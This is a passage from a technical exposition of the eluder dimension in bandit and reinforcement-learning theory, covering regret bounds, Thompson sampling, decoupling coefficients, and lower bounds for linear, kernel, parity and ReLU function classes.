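The lemma holds at every scale, so it limits the whole list of widths. We sort the widths from largest to smallest and now let $d=\dim_E(\mathcal F,1/T)$, where $T$ is the number of rounds. Widths below $1/T$ add up to at most 1. If the $k$-th largest width exceeds some $\varepsilon\ge1/T$, then at least $k$ rounds have width above $\varepsilon$, and the lemma gives $k\le(4\beta/\varepsilon^2+1)d$. For $k>d$, this means that the $k$-th largest width is at most $\sqrt{4\beta d/(k-d)}$, unless it is below $1/T$. The first $d$ widths cost at most $C$ each, and the sum of $1/\sqrt k$ up to $T$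 is at most $2\sqrt T$. Altogether,

$$\mathrm{Reg}(T)\;\le\;\sum_{t=1}^T w_t\;\le\;1+dC+4\sqrt{d\,\beta\,T}$$

whenever the confidence sets contain $f^\star$.

These constants come from Russo and Van Roy's longer paper, *Learning to Optimize Via Posterior Sampling*, and are correct. The bound in the 2013 conference paper can fail because it replaces the scale $1/T$ with a coarser one, the smallest distance between any two functions in the class, whenever that distance is above $1/T^2$. For example, suppose the class contains only two functions, which differ by 1 at one action and by less elsewhere. No action is independent at scale 1, so the dimension is 0 and the bound on the sum of widths is $1/T$, but the width in the first round can be 1. Using the scale $1/T^2$ throughout fixes the bound.

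Foster and Rakhlin use the scale $1/\sqrt T$ instead of $1/T$. The widths below this scale can then add up to $\sqrt T$ instead of 1, which does not change the order of the bound, and the eluder dimension at the coarser scale may be smaller.

In the final bound, $\beta$ is on the order of the logarithm of the covering number, which also appears in ordinary regression and reflects how hard it is to estimate a function from data. The eluder dimension reflects how well observations at some actions determine the rewards at others. For SquareCB, the corresponding factor is the number of actions $A$. When there are few actions but rewards depend on the context in a complicated way, $A$ can be far smaller than the eluder dimension, because the eluder dimension counts context–action pairs.

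### Linear rewards in numbers

Suppose each action has a known vector of $d$ features, and its mean reward is a weighted sum of them with unknown weights. If the feature and weight vectors have length at most 1, *Learning to Optimize Via Posterior Sampling* gives

$$\dim_E(\mathcal F,\varepsilon)\;\le\;\frac{3e}{e-1}\,d\,\ln\!\left(3+\frac{12}{\varepsilon^2}\right)+1.$$

The printed formula omits the bound on the length of the feature vectors, which should multiply $1/\varepsilon$, but here that bound is 1. The dimension is of order $d\log T$ at scale $1/T$. The logarithm of the covering number is also of order $d\log T$, so the regret is of order

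$$\sqrt{d\log T\cdot d\log T\cdot T}=d\sqrt T\log T.$$

No algorithm can improve on this bound by more than a factor of $\log T$. The bound does not depend on the number of actions, because playing one action also gives information about every other action whose features are not orthogonal to its own.

However, the constants are large. The table uses $d=10$, rewards between 0 and 1 (so $\sigma=1/2$), a covering distance of $1/T^2$ and a failure probability of $1/T$.

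| rounds $T$ | eluder dimension, at most | $\beta$ | regret bound | bound per round |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $10^6$ | 1,430 | 596 | 3.7 million | 3.7 |
| $10^8$ | 1,867 | 789 | 49 million | 0.49 |
| $10^{10}$ | 2,305 | 982 | 600 million | 0.06 |

The bound is still vacuous after a million rounds, because the regret per round can never exceed 1. It gives the right rate of growth for regret but a poor estimate of the amount on any particular problem.

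The general bound is also loose when the actions are unrelated. If $\mathcal F$ contains every function on $K$ actions, its eluder dimension is at most $K$, because an action is always $\varepsilon$-dependent on itself. The logarithm of its covering number is also proportional to $K$, so the general bound is of order $K\sqrt T$ up to logarithms. Russo and Van Roy obtain $\sqrt{KT\log T}$ for this problem by giving each action its own confidence interval. Using a single confidence set for the whole class makes the bound larger by a factor of about $\sqrt K$.

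### Why Thompson sampling obeys the same bound

The third step of the optimistic algorithm, finding the most optimistic action, can be NP-hard even when rewards are linear and the actions form a region defined by linear inequalities. Thompson sampling, which dates from 1933, avoids this search. The learner starts with a prior distribution over $\mathcal F$ and updates it to a posterior after each reward. In each round it draws one function from the posterior and plays the action that maximizes that function. In the linear example, finding this action only requires solving a linear program.

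The algorithm never forms a confidence set, but the analysis can. Given the data so far, the true function and the drawn function have the same distribution, so the best action $a^\star$ and the played action $A_t$ also have the same distribution. Any function $U_t$ that depends only on the data therefore has the same average value at both actions, and the expected regret in round $t$ equals

$$\mathbb E\big[U_t(A_t)-f^\star(A_t)\big]+\mathbb E\big[f^\star(a^\star)-U_t(a^\star)\big].$$

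If $U_t$ is the upper end of the confidence set and the set contains $f^\star$, the first term is at most the average width and the second is at most zero. *The Tilted Sampling Problem* bounds the contribution to regret when the set does not contain $f^\star$ by $2C$ per round. The counting lemma holds for any sequence of actions, whichever algorithm chose them, so the same sum of widths bounds the regret.

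The argument holds for every choice of confidence sets, so Thompson sampling benefits from the best choice without anyone having to find it. Russo and Van Roy ran a simulation with 100 actions, 10 features and 1,000 rounds. Thompson sampling had an average regret of 97.5, compared with 198.7 and 339.7 for two optimistic algorithms that used published confidence sets. An optimistic algorithm with its confidence parameter tuned to this problem had an average regret of 68.9, which suggests that the other two did worse because their confidence sets were loose, not because they were optimistic.

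### Sums in place of a longest sequence

Sorting the widths and counting them scale by scale is a roundabout way to bound their sum. A more direct route is to compare each new difference between two functions with their accumulated past differences. *The Tilted Sampling Problem* defines the squared eluder coefficient $\mathrm{EC}$ as the smallest number such that

$$\sum_{t=1}^T\frac{\big(f_t(a_t)-g_t(a_t)\big)^2}{\lambda+\sum_{s<t}\big(f_t(a_s)-g_t(a_s)\big)^2}\;\le\;\mathrm{EC}$$

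for all sequences of actions $a_t$ and pairs of functions $f_t,g_t$ in the class, where $\lambda>0$ is a fixed constant. A term is large only if two functions nearly agreed in the past and now disagree.

Any two functions in the confidence set have accumulated squared differences of at most $4\beta$. The squared width is therefore at most $\lambda+4\beta$ times the corresponding ratio, and summing over rounds gives

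$$\sum_{t=1}^T w_t^2\le(\lambda+4\beta)\,\mathrm{EC},\qquad \sum_{t=1}^T w_t\le\sqrt{(\lambda+4\beta)\,\mathrm{EC}\;T}.$$

The second inequality follows from the first by Cauchy–Schwarz. For the linear example with $T=10^8$ and $\lambda=1$, a calculation with determinants bounds the coefficient by about 253. This lowers the regret bound from 49 million to 8.9 million for the same algorithm and confidence sets.

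The coefficient stays close to the eluder dimension. If the eluder dimension grows only logarithmically as $\varepsilon$ shrinks, the coefficient also grows only logarithmically in $T$. If the dimension grows as $1/\varepsilon$, the coefficient is at most of order $T^{1/3}$, up to logarithmic factors.

Decoupling coefficients are closely related to the eluder dimension and came from work on a weakness of Thompson sampling. The algorithm's guarantee is an average over reward functions drawn from the prior, and for a particular function it can explore too little. If most of the posterior is on functions that underestimate an untried action's reward, the learner rarely plays that action, so it rarely gets the data to correct its mistake. *Feel-Good Thompson Sampling for Contextual Bandits and Reinforcement Learning* (2021) adds a term to the posterior that favours functions whose best action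 has a high predicted reward.

To analyse this method, one has to deal with the dependence between the drawn function $f$ and the action $a$ that maximises it. The learner picks $a$ because $f$ rates it highly, so $f$ tends to overestimate it. The decoupling coefficient $\mathrm{dc}$ is the smallest number such that, for every joint distribution of $f$ and $a$,

$$\mathbb E\big[f(a)-f^\star(a)\big]\;\le\;\sqrt{\mathrm{dc}\cdot\mathbb E\big[(f'(a)-f^\star(a))^2\big]},$$

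where $f'$ has the same distribution as $f$ but is independent of $a$. The right-hand side contains only ordinary prediction error, which past data can control. For linear functions with $d$ features the coefficient is at most $d$, with no logarithm.

A second version, from *A Provably Efficient Model-Free Posterior Sampling Method for Episodic Reinforcement Learning* (2022), applies to whole sequences instead of distributions. For all sequences of actions $a_t$ and functions $f_t$, and every $\gamma$ between 0 and 1, the coefficient $\mathrm{dc}_T$ satisfies

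$$\sum_{t=1}^T\big(f_t(a_t)-f^\star(a_t)\big)\;\le\;\frac{\mathrm{dc}_T}{4\gamma}+\gamma\sum_{t=1}^T\sum_{s<t}\big(f_t(a_s)-f^\star(a_s)\big)^2.$$

Applying the inequality $xy\le x^2/4\gamma+\gamma y^2$ to each round turns a bound on the sum of eluder ratios into a bound of this form. *Variance-Aware Feel-Good Thompson Sampling for Contextual Bandits* (2025) does this for general classes, with weights that account for the noise level. It handles rounds with a ratio above 1 separately. Only a few such rounds can occur, and each adds at most 1 to the left-hand side.

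For linear functions $\mathrm{dc}_T$ is of order $d\log T$. Until recently, the regret bounds based on these coefficients held only on average, and a direct conversion to a guarantee with failure probability $\delta$ would multiply them by $1/\delta$. Li, Zhao and Gu (2026), in *High-Probability Regret Bounds for Feel-Good Thompson Sampling*, reduced this cost to an added term. In the linear case, the regret is of order

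$$d\sqrt T\log T+\sqrt T\log(1/\delta)$$

with probability at least $1-\delta$. For a failure probability of one in a thousand, $1/\delta$ is 1,000 and $\log(1/\delta)$ is about 7. The language model GPT-6 Astra developed some of the proof ideas under the three authors' guidance.

### When only squared widths count

The sum of the widths grows as $\sqrt T$, but the sum of their squares grows only logarithmically in standard cases. This follows from the counting lemma, because the $k$-th largest squared width is at most of order $\beta d/k$ and the sum of $1/k$ for $k$ up to $T$ is about $\log T$. The faster rate does not help in the usual bandit problem, where a small error about which action is best can add regret proportional to the error rather than to its square.

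*The Tilted Sampling Problem* replaces the goal of finding the best action with one for which the squares do matter. The learner has to choose actions at random with probabilities proportional to

$$\mu(a)\,e^{f^\star(a)/\theta},$$

where $\mu$ is a given base distribution and the temperature $\theta$ sets how strongly the target favours high rewards. Fine-tuning a language model on human preferences, while keeping it close to the original model, has a target of this form. The sampling regret is $\theta$ times the sum over rounds of the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how far one distribution is from another, between the learner's distribution and the target. It equals the learner's shortfall in average reward after a penalty for departing from $\mu$. This objective is smooth and the target maximises it, so a small error in the estimated rewards costs an amount proportional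 to the square of the error.

The optimistic version of the algorithm puts the upper confidence values $U_t$ in place of $f^\star$ in the formula and samples from the resulting distribution. Apart from the small cost of failed confidence sets, its expected sampling regret is at most the smaller of

$$\mathbb E\sum_{t=1}^T w_t\qquad\text{and}\qquad\frac{1}{2\theta}\,\mathbb E\sum_{t=1}^T w_t^2.$$

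For the linear example at temperature 0.1, the second bound grows from about 4.0 million after $10^8$ rounds to 6.3 million after $10^{10}$, while the first grows from 8.9 million to about 112 million. The second bound gets looser as the temperature falls. At temperature 0.01, it is about 40 million after $10^8$ rounds, so the first bound is tighter.

A variant of Thompson sampling has the same guarantees up to constants, averaged over the prior. A learner that samples according to any estimate within the confidence bounds, without optimism, also gets a logarithmic rate, but with an extra factor of $e^{C/\theta}$. For $C=1$ and a temperature of $\theta=0.1$, this factor is about 22,000. At high temperatures, random sampling provides enough exploration, but as the temperature approaches zero, the learner needs optimism. These logarithmic rates don't contradict the $\sqrt T$ rate for ordinary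 regret, because the target distribution itself assigns probability to inferior actions.

### Independence without squares

Squared error suits noise of roughly constant size. When the outcomes are rare clicks on an advertisement, logarithmic loss is a better choice, and the squares in the definition of eluder dimension no longer match the learner's confidence sets. The $\ell_1$-eluder dimension, which Bakhtiari, Ayoub and colleagues (2026), in *Eluder dimension*, credit to Liu and co-authors, applies to a class $\Psi$ of error functions. A point $x$ is $\varepsilon$-independent of $z_1,\dots,z_n$ if some $\psi\in\Psi$ has

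$$\sum_{i=1}^n|\psi(z_i)|\le\varepsilon\qquad\text{and}\qquad|\psi(x)|>\varepsilon.$$

The dimension is again the length of the longest sequence of independent points at any scale of at least $\varepsilon$. If $\Psi$ contains the squared differences between functions and $f^\star$, this dimension at scale $\varepsilon^2$ equals the fixed-reference eluder dimension at scale $\varepsilon$. If $\Psi$ instead contains the differences themselves, the $\ell_1$ dimension is at most the squared version, because errors whose absolute values sum to at most $\varepsilon$ have squares that sum to at most $\varepsilon^2$.

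The argument with the bins works here too. If past data limit the sum of absolute errors to $\beta$, at most $(\beta/\varepsilon+1)d$ rounds can have an error above $\varepsilon$, where $d$ is now the $\ell_1$ dimension. The total error over $T$ rounds is then of order $d\beta\log T$. Bakhtiari and colleagues take $\Psi$ to be the expected excess loss of each function, for whatever loss the learner uses to fit its data. Their regret bounds shrink when the best action has a low cost, but to obtain them they also have to restrict the dimension to functions close to the truth.

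## Which function classes have small eluder dimension?

The regret bound for optimistic exploration is useful only if the eluder dimension is small. This is easiest to guarantee when the functions' domain has few points, because the dimension can't exceed the number of points. For infinite domains, most known bounds start from linear functions.

### Linear functions

Suppose that each function has the form $\langle w,\phi(x)\rangle$, where $\phi(x)$ is a vector of $d$ known features of length at most 1 and $w$ is a weight vector of length at most $R$. The eluder dimension is then of order $d\log(R/\varepsilon)$. To prove the upper bound, we follow the determinant of the matrix

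$$V_i=\lambda I+\sum_{j<i}\phi(x_j)\phi(x_j)^\top,\qquad \lambda=\frac{\varepsilon^2}{4R^2},$$

which measures how much of the feature space the earlier points have explored. If $x_i$ is $\varepsilon$-independent of those points, two functions nearly agree on them but differ by more than $\varepsilon$ at $x_i$. The difference $w$ between their weight vectors has length at most $2R$, so $w^\top V_iw\le2\varepsilon^2$. By Cauchy–Schwarz, $\phi(x_i)^\top V_i^{-1}\phi(x_i)$ is then more than $1/2$, which means that adding $x_i$ multiplies the determinant by more than $3/2$.

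After $m$ points, the determinant has grown by a factor of more than $(3/2)^m$. Because the features have length at most 1, this factor is at most $(1+4mR^2/(d\varepsilon^2))^d$. Taking $d$-th roots gives $(3/2)^{m/d} < 1+4mR^2/(d\varepsilon^2)$. The left side is exponential in $m/d$ and the right side is linear, so $m$ is at most of order $d\log(R/\varepsilon)$.

Li and colleagues include a matching lower bound that they credit to Gaurav Mahajan. With one feature and $R=1$, the construction uses the points $\dots,\tfrac14,\tfrac12,1$ in increasing order and pairs each point with the linear function whose value there is just above $\varepsilon$. That function's value halves at each earlier point, so its squared values at the earlier points sum to only about $\varepsilon^2/3$. A point smaller than $\varepsilon$ would need a weight above 1, which limits the sequence to about $\log_2(1/\varepsilon)$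 points. With $d$ features, the same sequence can be placed along every coordinate axis. For $d=10$, $R=1$ and $\varepsilon=0.01$, this gives 70 points, while the determinant argument allows at most 348.

Polynomials are linear in products of the inputs. For quadratic functions of $p$ features, *Steering No-Regret Agents in MFGs under Model Uncertainty* (2025) quotes an eluder dimension bound of order $p^2\log(p/\varepsilon)$. The determinant argument also works for some nonlinear functions. *Minimax-Optimal Policy Regret in Partially Observable Markov Games* (2026) considers errors of the form $\|Av\|_1$, the sum of the absolute outputs when an unknown matrix $A$ acts on a known vector $v$. If we compare these errors with zero and fix the sign of each output, the sum becomes linear in $A$. If $A$ comes from a $p$-dimensional space, the eluder dimension is of order $p$ times a logarithm,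 and the number of outputs appears only inside it.

Restricting the weights does not necessarily reduce the eluder dimension. Dong, Yang and Ma (2022), in *Provable Model-based Nonlinear Bandit and Reinforcement Learning*, point out that the dimension is still at least of order $d$ when only a few of the $d$ weights can be nonzero. Even with a single nonzero weight, the class contains Russo and Van Roy's example in which only one of $d$ actions gives a reward.

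### Generalised linear functions

A generalised linear model passes a weighted sum of features through an increasing function $\sigma$, called the link, so that $f(x)=\sigma(\langle w,\phi(x)\rangle)$. It can need far fewer features than a linear model. For example, with an exponential link, the single feature $x$ is enough to represent every function $e^{\theta x}$ on the interval from 0 to 1, whereas a linear model would need infinitely many features.

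Suppose the slope of the link is always between $\mu$ and $L$. If two functions differ by more than $\varepsilon$ at the new point, their weighted sums may differ by as little as $\varepsilon/L$. At the earlier points, the sums may differ by as much as $\varepsilon/\mu$ even though the outputs nearly agree. A new point is then sure to multiply the determinant only by $1+\mu^2/2L^2$, and the bound becomes

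$$\text{order}\quad d\,\frac{L^2}{\mu^2}\log\frac{RL}{\varepsilon}.$$

The logistic link $1/(1+e^{-z})$ turns a weighted sum into a probability. If the sums lie between $-5$ and 5, its slope ranges from 0.0066 to 0.25, and the extra factor is about 1,400. If they lie between $-10$ and 10, the factor is about 30 million.

Li and colleagues left open whether the factor $(L/\mu)^2$ is necessary. For the logistic link, Bakhtiari and colleagues have since shown that some dependence on the slopes is unavoidable, but not that the square is the right power. They measured errors by the expected excess logarithmic loss and found classes whose $\ell_1$-eluder dimension grows exponentially with $S$, the largest length of a weight vector, provided there are more than $S$ features. But the exponent is $S/4300$, so their lower bound exceeds the number of features only when $S$ is above about 53,000.

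They also showed how to avoid the factor by restricting the definition to scales below about a quarter of the smallest slope, which makes the dimension at most of order $d\log(1+S^2L/\varepsilon)$. In their regret bound for the logistic model, the exponential dependence on $S$ then appears only in terms that grow at most logarithmically with the number of rounds.

### Kernel classes

A kernel is a function $K(x,x')$ that measures how similar two points are. It defines a space of functions, called a reproducing kernel Hilbert space, whose members are linear in a possibly infinite list of features. The number of features is then no guide to the eluder dimension, but the determinant argument still works. The information gain of $k$ points is

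$$\gamma=\log\det\left(I+\tfrac1\lambda K_k\right),$$

where $K_k$ is the table of similarities between them. With the same $\lambda$ as before, every $\varepsilon$-independent point adds more than $\log\frac32$ to this quantity.

Huang, Kakade and colleagues (2021) prove in *A Short Note on the Relationship of Information Gain and Eluder Dimension* that the eluder dimension is less than the smallest $k$ for which every set of $k$ points has information gain at most $k\log\frac32$. A converse also holds, because a point that adds more than $\log2$ to the gain must be independent of the earlier ones. For functions of norm at most $R$ in a reproducing kernel Hilbert space, the eluder dimension and this $k$ therefore agree up to a logarithmic factor.

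How fast the dimension grows depends on how quickly the kernel's eigenvalues fall. If the $i$-th eigenvalue falls as $i^{-b}$ and the points have $p$ coordinates, the dimension is, up to logarithms, at most of order

$$\left(\frac1\varepsilon\right)^{\frac{2(b+p)}{b(b-1)}}.$$

With two coordinates this is about $\varepsilon^{-0.27}$ for $b=10$ and $\varepsilon^{-1}$ for $b=4$.

Huang and colleagues knew of no commonly used function class with vector space structure and bounded eluder dimension that lay outside a space of this kind. This suggests that the classes with small eluder dimension may be just the linear ones, possibly composed with a link function. If so, regret bounds based on eluder dimension would add nothing to the older bounds for generalised linear models.

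### Parities

Li and colleagues tested this suspicion with the parity functions on $d$ bits, with values $-1$ and $1$. Two parities differ by either 0 or 2 at any point. So in an eluder sequence at a scale below 2, if the squared differences between two parities at the earlier points sum to less than 4, the parities agree at all of those points.

Among the bits that exactly one of the two parities uses, the number of 1s is even at every earlier point, so it is also even at every sum of earlier points modulo 2. At the new point this number is odd, so the new point is not such a sum. The points are therefore linearly independent modulo 2, and there can be at most $d$ of them, as in the earlier example with 10 bits.

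Representing the class of parity functions as a generalised linear model takes far more than $d$ features. If an increasing link produces the values $-1$ and 1, some cutoff separates the weighted sums that give 1 from those that give $-1$. With one extra feature for the cutoff, the sign of a linear function gives the parity. The sign-rank of a class is the smallest number of features with which signs of linear functions can represent it, so a generalised linear model needs at least the sign-rank minus 1.

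Forster proved in 2002 that the sign-rank of the parities is at least $2^{d/2}$. According to Blondal and colleagues, the best lower bound for any explicit table had until then been its VC dimension. The parities form a table with $N=2^d$ rows and $N$ columns, whose rows are orthogonal. Suppose unit vectors $u_f$ and $v_x$ in $r$ dimensions represent the table, so that $\langle u_f,v_x\rangle$ always has the sign of $f(x)$. Forster showed that we can choose the coordinates so that the vectors $v_x$ are evenly spread, in the sense that $\sum_x\langle u,v_x\rangle^2=N/r$ for every unit vector $u$. No product exceeds 1 in size, so

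$$\frac{N^2}{r}\;\le\;\sum_{f,x}\langle u_f,v_x\rangle^2\;\le\;\sum_{f,x}f(x)\langle u_f,v_x\rangle\;\le\;N\sqrt N.$$

The last inequality holds because the rows are orthogonal. Therefore $r\ge\sqrt N=2^{d/2}$. For 20 bits, the eluder dimension is at most 20, but a generalised linear model needs at least 1,023 features, whichever increasing link function it uses.

Li and colleagues also looked for a larger gap, and proved that for every $N$, some class on $N$ points has a sign-rank of at least order $N^{1/9}/\log N$, although no eluder sequence around one fixed reference function is longer than 4. Their proof counts $N\times N$ tables and does not construct an explicit example. At most $2^{O(rN\log N)}$ tables have sign-rank $r$ or less, and at least $2^{\Omega(N^{10/9})}$ have no eluder sequence longer than 4 around the reference function. Some tables in the second group must therefore have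 a large sign-rank.

They conjectured that the same is possible with short eluder sequences around every function in the class. Blondal and colleagues disproved this by bounding the sign-rank in terms of the star number alone, though their bound is doubly exponential. Hanneke's count of functions gives a much simpler disproof for the eluder dimension. A 0/1 class with eluder dimension $k$ has at most $2^k$ functions, so it is linear in at most $2^k$ features, one for the value of each function. A small eluder dimension therefore implies linearity, but possibly in exponentially many features.

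### A single ReLU

A rectified linear unit, or ReLU, computes $\max(0,\langle w,x\rangle+b)$ and is a basic building block of neural networks. It is a generalised linear model with $d+1$ features, but its link is flat when $\langle w,x\rangle+b$ is negative. The smallest slope $\mu$ is therefore 0, which makes the bound with $(L/\mu)^2$ infinite.

Li and colleagues proved that the eluder dimension really is exponential in $d$, and Dong and colleagues independently found a similar result. If the points lie in the unit ball and $\|w\|^2+b^2\le R^2$, Li and colleagues give the lower bound

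$$\left(\frac{R}{4\varepsilon}\right)^{d/2}\qquad\text{for }\varepsilon<R/4.$$

For $R=2$, we choose as many points as possible on the unit sphere such that any two have an inner product of at most $1-\varepsilon$. Each chosen point $u$ defines a function $f_u(x)=\max(0,\langle u,x\rangle-(1-\varepsilon))$.

```
 f_u(x)
   ε |                                     /   x = u
     |                                   /
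   0 |_________________________________/
    -1                               1-ε   1
      all the other chosen points         inner product of u and x
```

Each $f_u$ is positive at its own point and 0 at all the others, so the points form a star set around the zero function. Each point excludes only a small cap of the sphere around it, and in high dimensions such a cap is a minute fraction of the surface. (For very small $\varepsilon$, one sphere holds somewhat fewer points than the formula states. An eluder sequence can make up the difference by going through concentric spheres from the inside out.)

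The table compares a ReLU with linear functions $\langle w,x\rangle+b$ under the same limits on $w$ and $b$, for $R=2$ and $\varepsilon=0.05$.

| inputs $d$ | eluder dimension, linear | eluder dimension, ReLU |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | at most 350 | at least 100,000 |
| 20 | at most 669 | at least 10 billion |
| 40 | at most 1,306 | at least $10^{20}$ |

A small change to this construction shows that the factor $(L/\mu)^2$ is necessary for general links. We replace the flat part of the ReLU with a line of slope $\mu$, which gives a "leaky" ReLU with $L=1$. We then choose points on the sphere with pairwise inner products of at most $1/2$, and apply the new link to $\langle u,x\rangle-\frac12$. This function equals $1/2$ at $u$ and is at most $1.5\mu$ in size at every other chosen point. At a scale just below $1/2$, the sum of squares stays within the allowance for about $1/(9\mu^2)$ points (1,100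 for $\mu=0.01$). That many points fit on the sphere once $d$ is of order $\log(1/\mu)$. With more inputs, we can repeat the construction on separate groups of coordinates to recover the factor $d$ in the upper bound, up to logarithms. The logistic link has no such sharp bend, so this construction does not determine the right power of $L/\mu$ for it.

### What this means for neural networks

A network that contains ReLUs has an eluder dimension at least as large as that of a single ReLU. Using a strictly increasing link, such as a leaky ReLU, lowers the eluder dimension only for a single unit, since Dong and colleagues note that a two-layer network can combine leaky ReLUs into an ordinary ReLU.

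For a single ReLU with 20 inputs, the eluder dimension at scale $1/T$ or $1/\sqrt T$ exceeds $T$ for all but the first few values of $T$, so the usual regret bound is never informative. The bound can eventually become informative at a coarser scale, but guaranteeing an average regret below 0.1 requires a scale below 0.1, where the dimension is at least 9.7 million. With the constants of the optimistic algorithm, the bound gives this guarantee only after more than 15 billion rounds.

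Optimism can itself make learning slow, even when the analysis is tight. Dong and colleagues studied a reward that is linear in the action, with a learner that uses a class of two-layer networks containing that reward. Even with the tightest possible upper confidence bounds, the optimistic algorithm needs exponentially many rounds. It keeps trying actions for which some network consistent with the data so far predicts a high reward, and each low reward it observes rules out only a tiny part of the class. Whether ReLU rewards are hard for every algorithm is a separate question from how large their eluder dimension is.

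### Uniform covers

For real-valued classes in general, Hanneke found that covering numbers decide whether the eluder dimension is finite. Let $N(\varepsilon)$ be the covering number at distance $\varepsilon$ of a class of functions with values between 0 and 1. If $N(\varepsilon)$ is infinite, the eluder dimension at scale $\varepsilon$ is infinite too. Hanneke also proved that

$$\left\lfloor\frac{2\ln N(3\varepsilon)}{\ln\!\big(\tfrac{4}{\varepsilon^2}\ln N(3\varepsilon)\big)}\right\rfloor\;\le\;\dim_E(\mathcal F,\varepsilon)\;\le\;4\,N(\varepsilon/4).$$

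The proof of the upper bound assigns each function $f_i$ in an eluder sequence to a member of the cover within $\varepsilon/4$ of it. Two functions assigned to the same member differ by at most $\varepsilon/2$ everywhere. If $f_i$ is the earlier of the two, it differs from the reference by more than $\varepsilon$ at $x_i$, so the later function differs from the reference there by more than $\varepsilon/2$. The squares of the later function's differences from the reference at earlier points must sum to at most $\varepsilon^2$, so at most three of those differences can be this large. Therefore, at most four functions can share a member of the cover.

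The lower bound extends the pigeonhole argument for 0/1 functions. At each step, we pick a point at which two of the remaining functions differ by more than $3\varepsilon$, divide the range of values there into narrow bands, and keep the functions in the band that is hardest to cover. At least one of the two functions differs at that point by more than $\varepsilon$ from any function that remains at the end. The bands are narrow enough that the differences between these functions at earlier points stay within the limit set by the definition of eluder dimension.

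The eluder dimension of linear functions is near the lower bound, while that of ReLUs is far above it. Any cover of the linear functions $\langle w,x\rangle+b$ gives an equally good cover of the corresponding ReLUs, because replacing negative values with 0 never increases the distance between two functions. The logarithm of the covering number is therefore at most of order $d\log(1/\varepsilon)$ for both, so it does not explain the exponential difference in the table.

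Some simple classes have no finite cover. The nondecreasing functions on the interval from 0 to 1 include a step at every position, and any two different steps differ by 1 somewhere, so the eluder dimension is infinite at every scale below $1/2$. A bandit learner with this class still needs no exploration, because the highest action is always optimal.

The regret bound multiplies the eluder dimension by the logarithm of the covering number, and Hanneke's inequality shows that these two factors are not independent. At comparable scales, the eluder dimension is itself at least the logarithm of the covering number, up to logarithmic factors. The bound $\sqrt{\dim_E\cdot\log N\cdot T}$ therefore can't be much smaller than

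$$\log N\cdot\sqrt T.$$

For $d$ linear features, the general bound gives the correct rate, about $d\sqrt T$. For unrelated actions, it is larger than the bound from separate confidence intervals, and no sharper estimate of the eluder dimension could remove the difference.

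## How is eluder dimension carried from one decision to many?

A bandit learner fits its functions to rewards it has observed. When a task involves several decisions, the learner must also estimate the reward still to come. In the two-lever example, a learner that goes right and pulls the bad lever would record a value of 0.1 for going right. Once it finds the good lever, it should change the value recorded for that past move to 0.8.

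The label for a past action is its reward plus the learner's current estimate of the best value in the next state, so it changes from episode to episode. The learner also computes this estimate from the same data it is about to fit. The usual proofs for regression don't apply here, because they require a target function that is fixed before the data are seen.

### How errors add up

Suppose that in episode $k$ the learner has estimates $Q_h^k$ that are optimistic, meaning never below $Q_h^\star$, and takes the action with the highest estimate at each step. Its loss in that episode then satisfies

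$$V^\star-V^{\pi^k}\;\le\;\sum_{h=1}^{H}\mathbb E_{\pi^k}\Big[Q_h^k(x_h,a_h)-(\mathcal T_hQ_{h+1}^k)(x_h,a_h)\Big].$$

This is because the estimate in the first state equals the reward plus the estimated value of the next state plus a one-step error, while the true value of $\pi^k$ equals the reward plus the true value of the next state. Subtracting cancels the reward and leaves the one-step error plus the gap between the estimated and true values one step later.

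The errors of the $H$ steps add up rather than multiply. Only errors at states and actions that the learner visits in that episode count, so each large error gives the learner a data point where the error occurred. As in bandits, the remaining steps are to bound each error by the width of a confidence set and to sum the widths with the counting lemma.

The lemma needs one change, which Osband and Van Roy (2014), in *Model-based Reinforcement Learning and the Eluder Dimension*, made when they first applied the eluder dimension to decision processes. The learner updates its confidence set only between episodes. In the argument with the bins, up to $H-1$ bins may contain a point from the current episode, which the confidence set does not yet take into account. The number of steps with width above $\varepsilon$ is therefore at most

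$$\left(\frac{4\beta}{\varepsilon^2}+H\right)\dim_E(\mathcal F,\varepsilon).$$

The bounds below assume rewards between 0 and 1 at every step, so the total reward in an episode of $H$ steps is at most $H$. The delay then adds at most about $H^2\dim_E$ to the regret, no matter how many episodes follow.

### Predicting the next state

Osband and Van Roy assume one known class for the reward function and another for the transitions, where a transition function gives the average next state as a vector. Their algorithm extends Thompson sampling. Before each episode, the learner draws a complete decision process from its posterior, works out the optimal policy for it, and follows that policy until the episode ends. On average over the prior, the regret from not knowing the transitions is of order

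$$L\,\sigma\sqrt{d_K\,d_E\,HK},$$

up to logarithms, where $\sigma$ is the noise level. The eluder dimension $d_E$ of the transition class now measures differences between vectors. The Kolmogorov dimension $d_K$ is the rate at which the logarithm of the covering number grows with $\log(1/\varepsilon)$, which is $d$ for linear functions with $d$ parameters. The rewards add a similar term without $L$.

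The constant $L$ limits how much the future value can change when the average next state moves by one unit, so it converts errors about states into errors about value. With $S$ separate states, each written as a vector with a single 1, the average next state is a list of probabilities. If half of the states are worth $H$ and the rest are worth 0, moving all the probability, spread evenly, from one half to the other changes the value by $H$ but moves the vector by only $2/\sqrt S$. So $L$ is at least $H\sqrt S/2$, which makes the bound depend on the number of states again.

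### Predicting only the value of the next state

A learner can avoid the constant $L$ by judging each model on the quantity that matters for regret. Ayoub, Jia and colleagues (2020), in *Model-Based Reinforcement Learning with Value-Targeted Regression*, proposed an optimistic algorithm that does this. In each episode the learner

1. finds, among all models in its confidence set, the one with the highest optimal value, and computes the value functions $V_h^k$ for that model;
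2. plays the optimal policy of that model;
3. labels each transition from $(x_h,a_h)$ to $x_{h+1}$ with the number $V_{h+1}^k(x_{h+1})$;
4. refits the model by least squares, so that its predicted average of $V_{h+1}^k$ at the next state is close to these labels, and keeps all models whose predictions are close to those of the fit.

Each label is computed with the value function in use when the data was collected, so the regression combines labels from different value functions. The regression is still valid because the class contains functions of three arguments, $f_P(x,a,V)=\mathbb E_{x'\sim P(x,a)}[V(x')]$, and the learner fixes $V$ before it sees the next state. If $V$ is the same at every possible next state, the label gives no information about the model, but errors in the model also don't affect the predicted value.

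With $d_E$ and $N$ the eluder dimension and covering number of this class, the regret is of order

$$\sqrt{H^3\,d_E\,\log N\;K}.$$

Two of the three factors of $H$ come from $\beta$, because the labels range from 0 to $H$, and the third comes from the $HK$ steps. When the true model is a weighted mixture of $d$ known models with unknown weights, $f_P$ is linear in the weights and the bound is $d\sqrt{H^3K}$, in which the numbers of states and actions do not appear. The bound is weak when the learner knows nothing about the transitions, because a mixture then needs one weight for every state, action and next state. With 10 states and 2 actions, the bound has a factor of $d = 200$, whereas the best possible regret for a table has a factor of $\sqrt{20}$.

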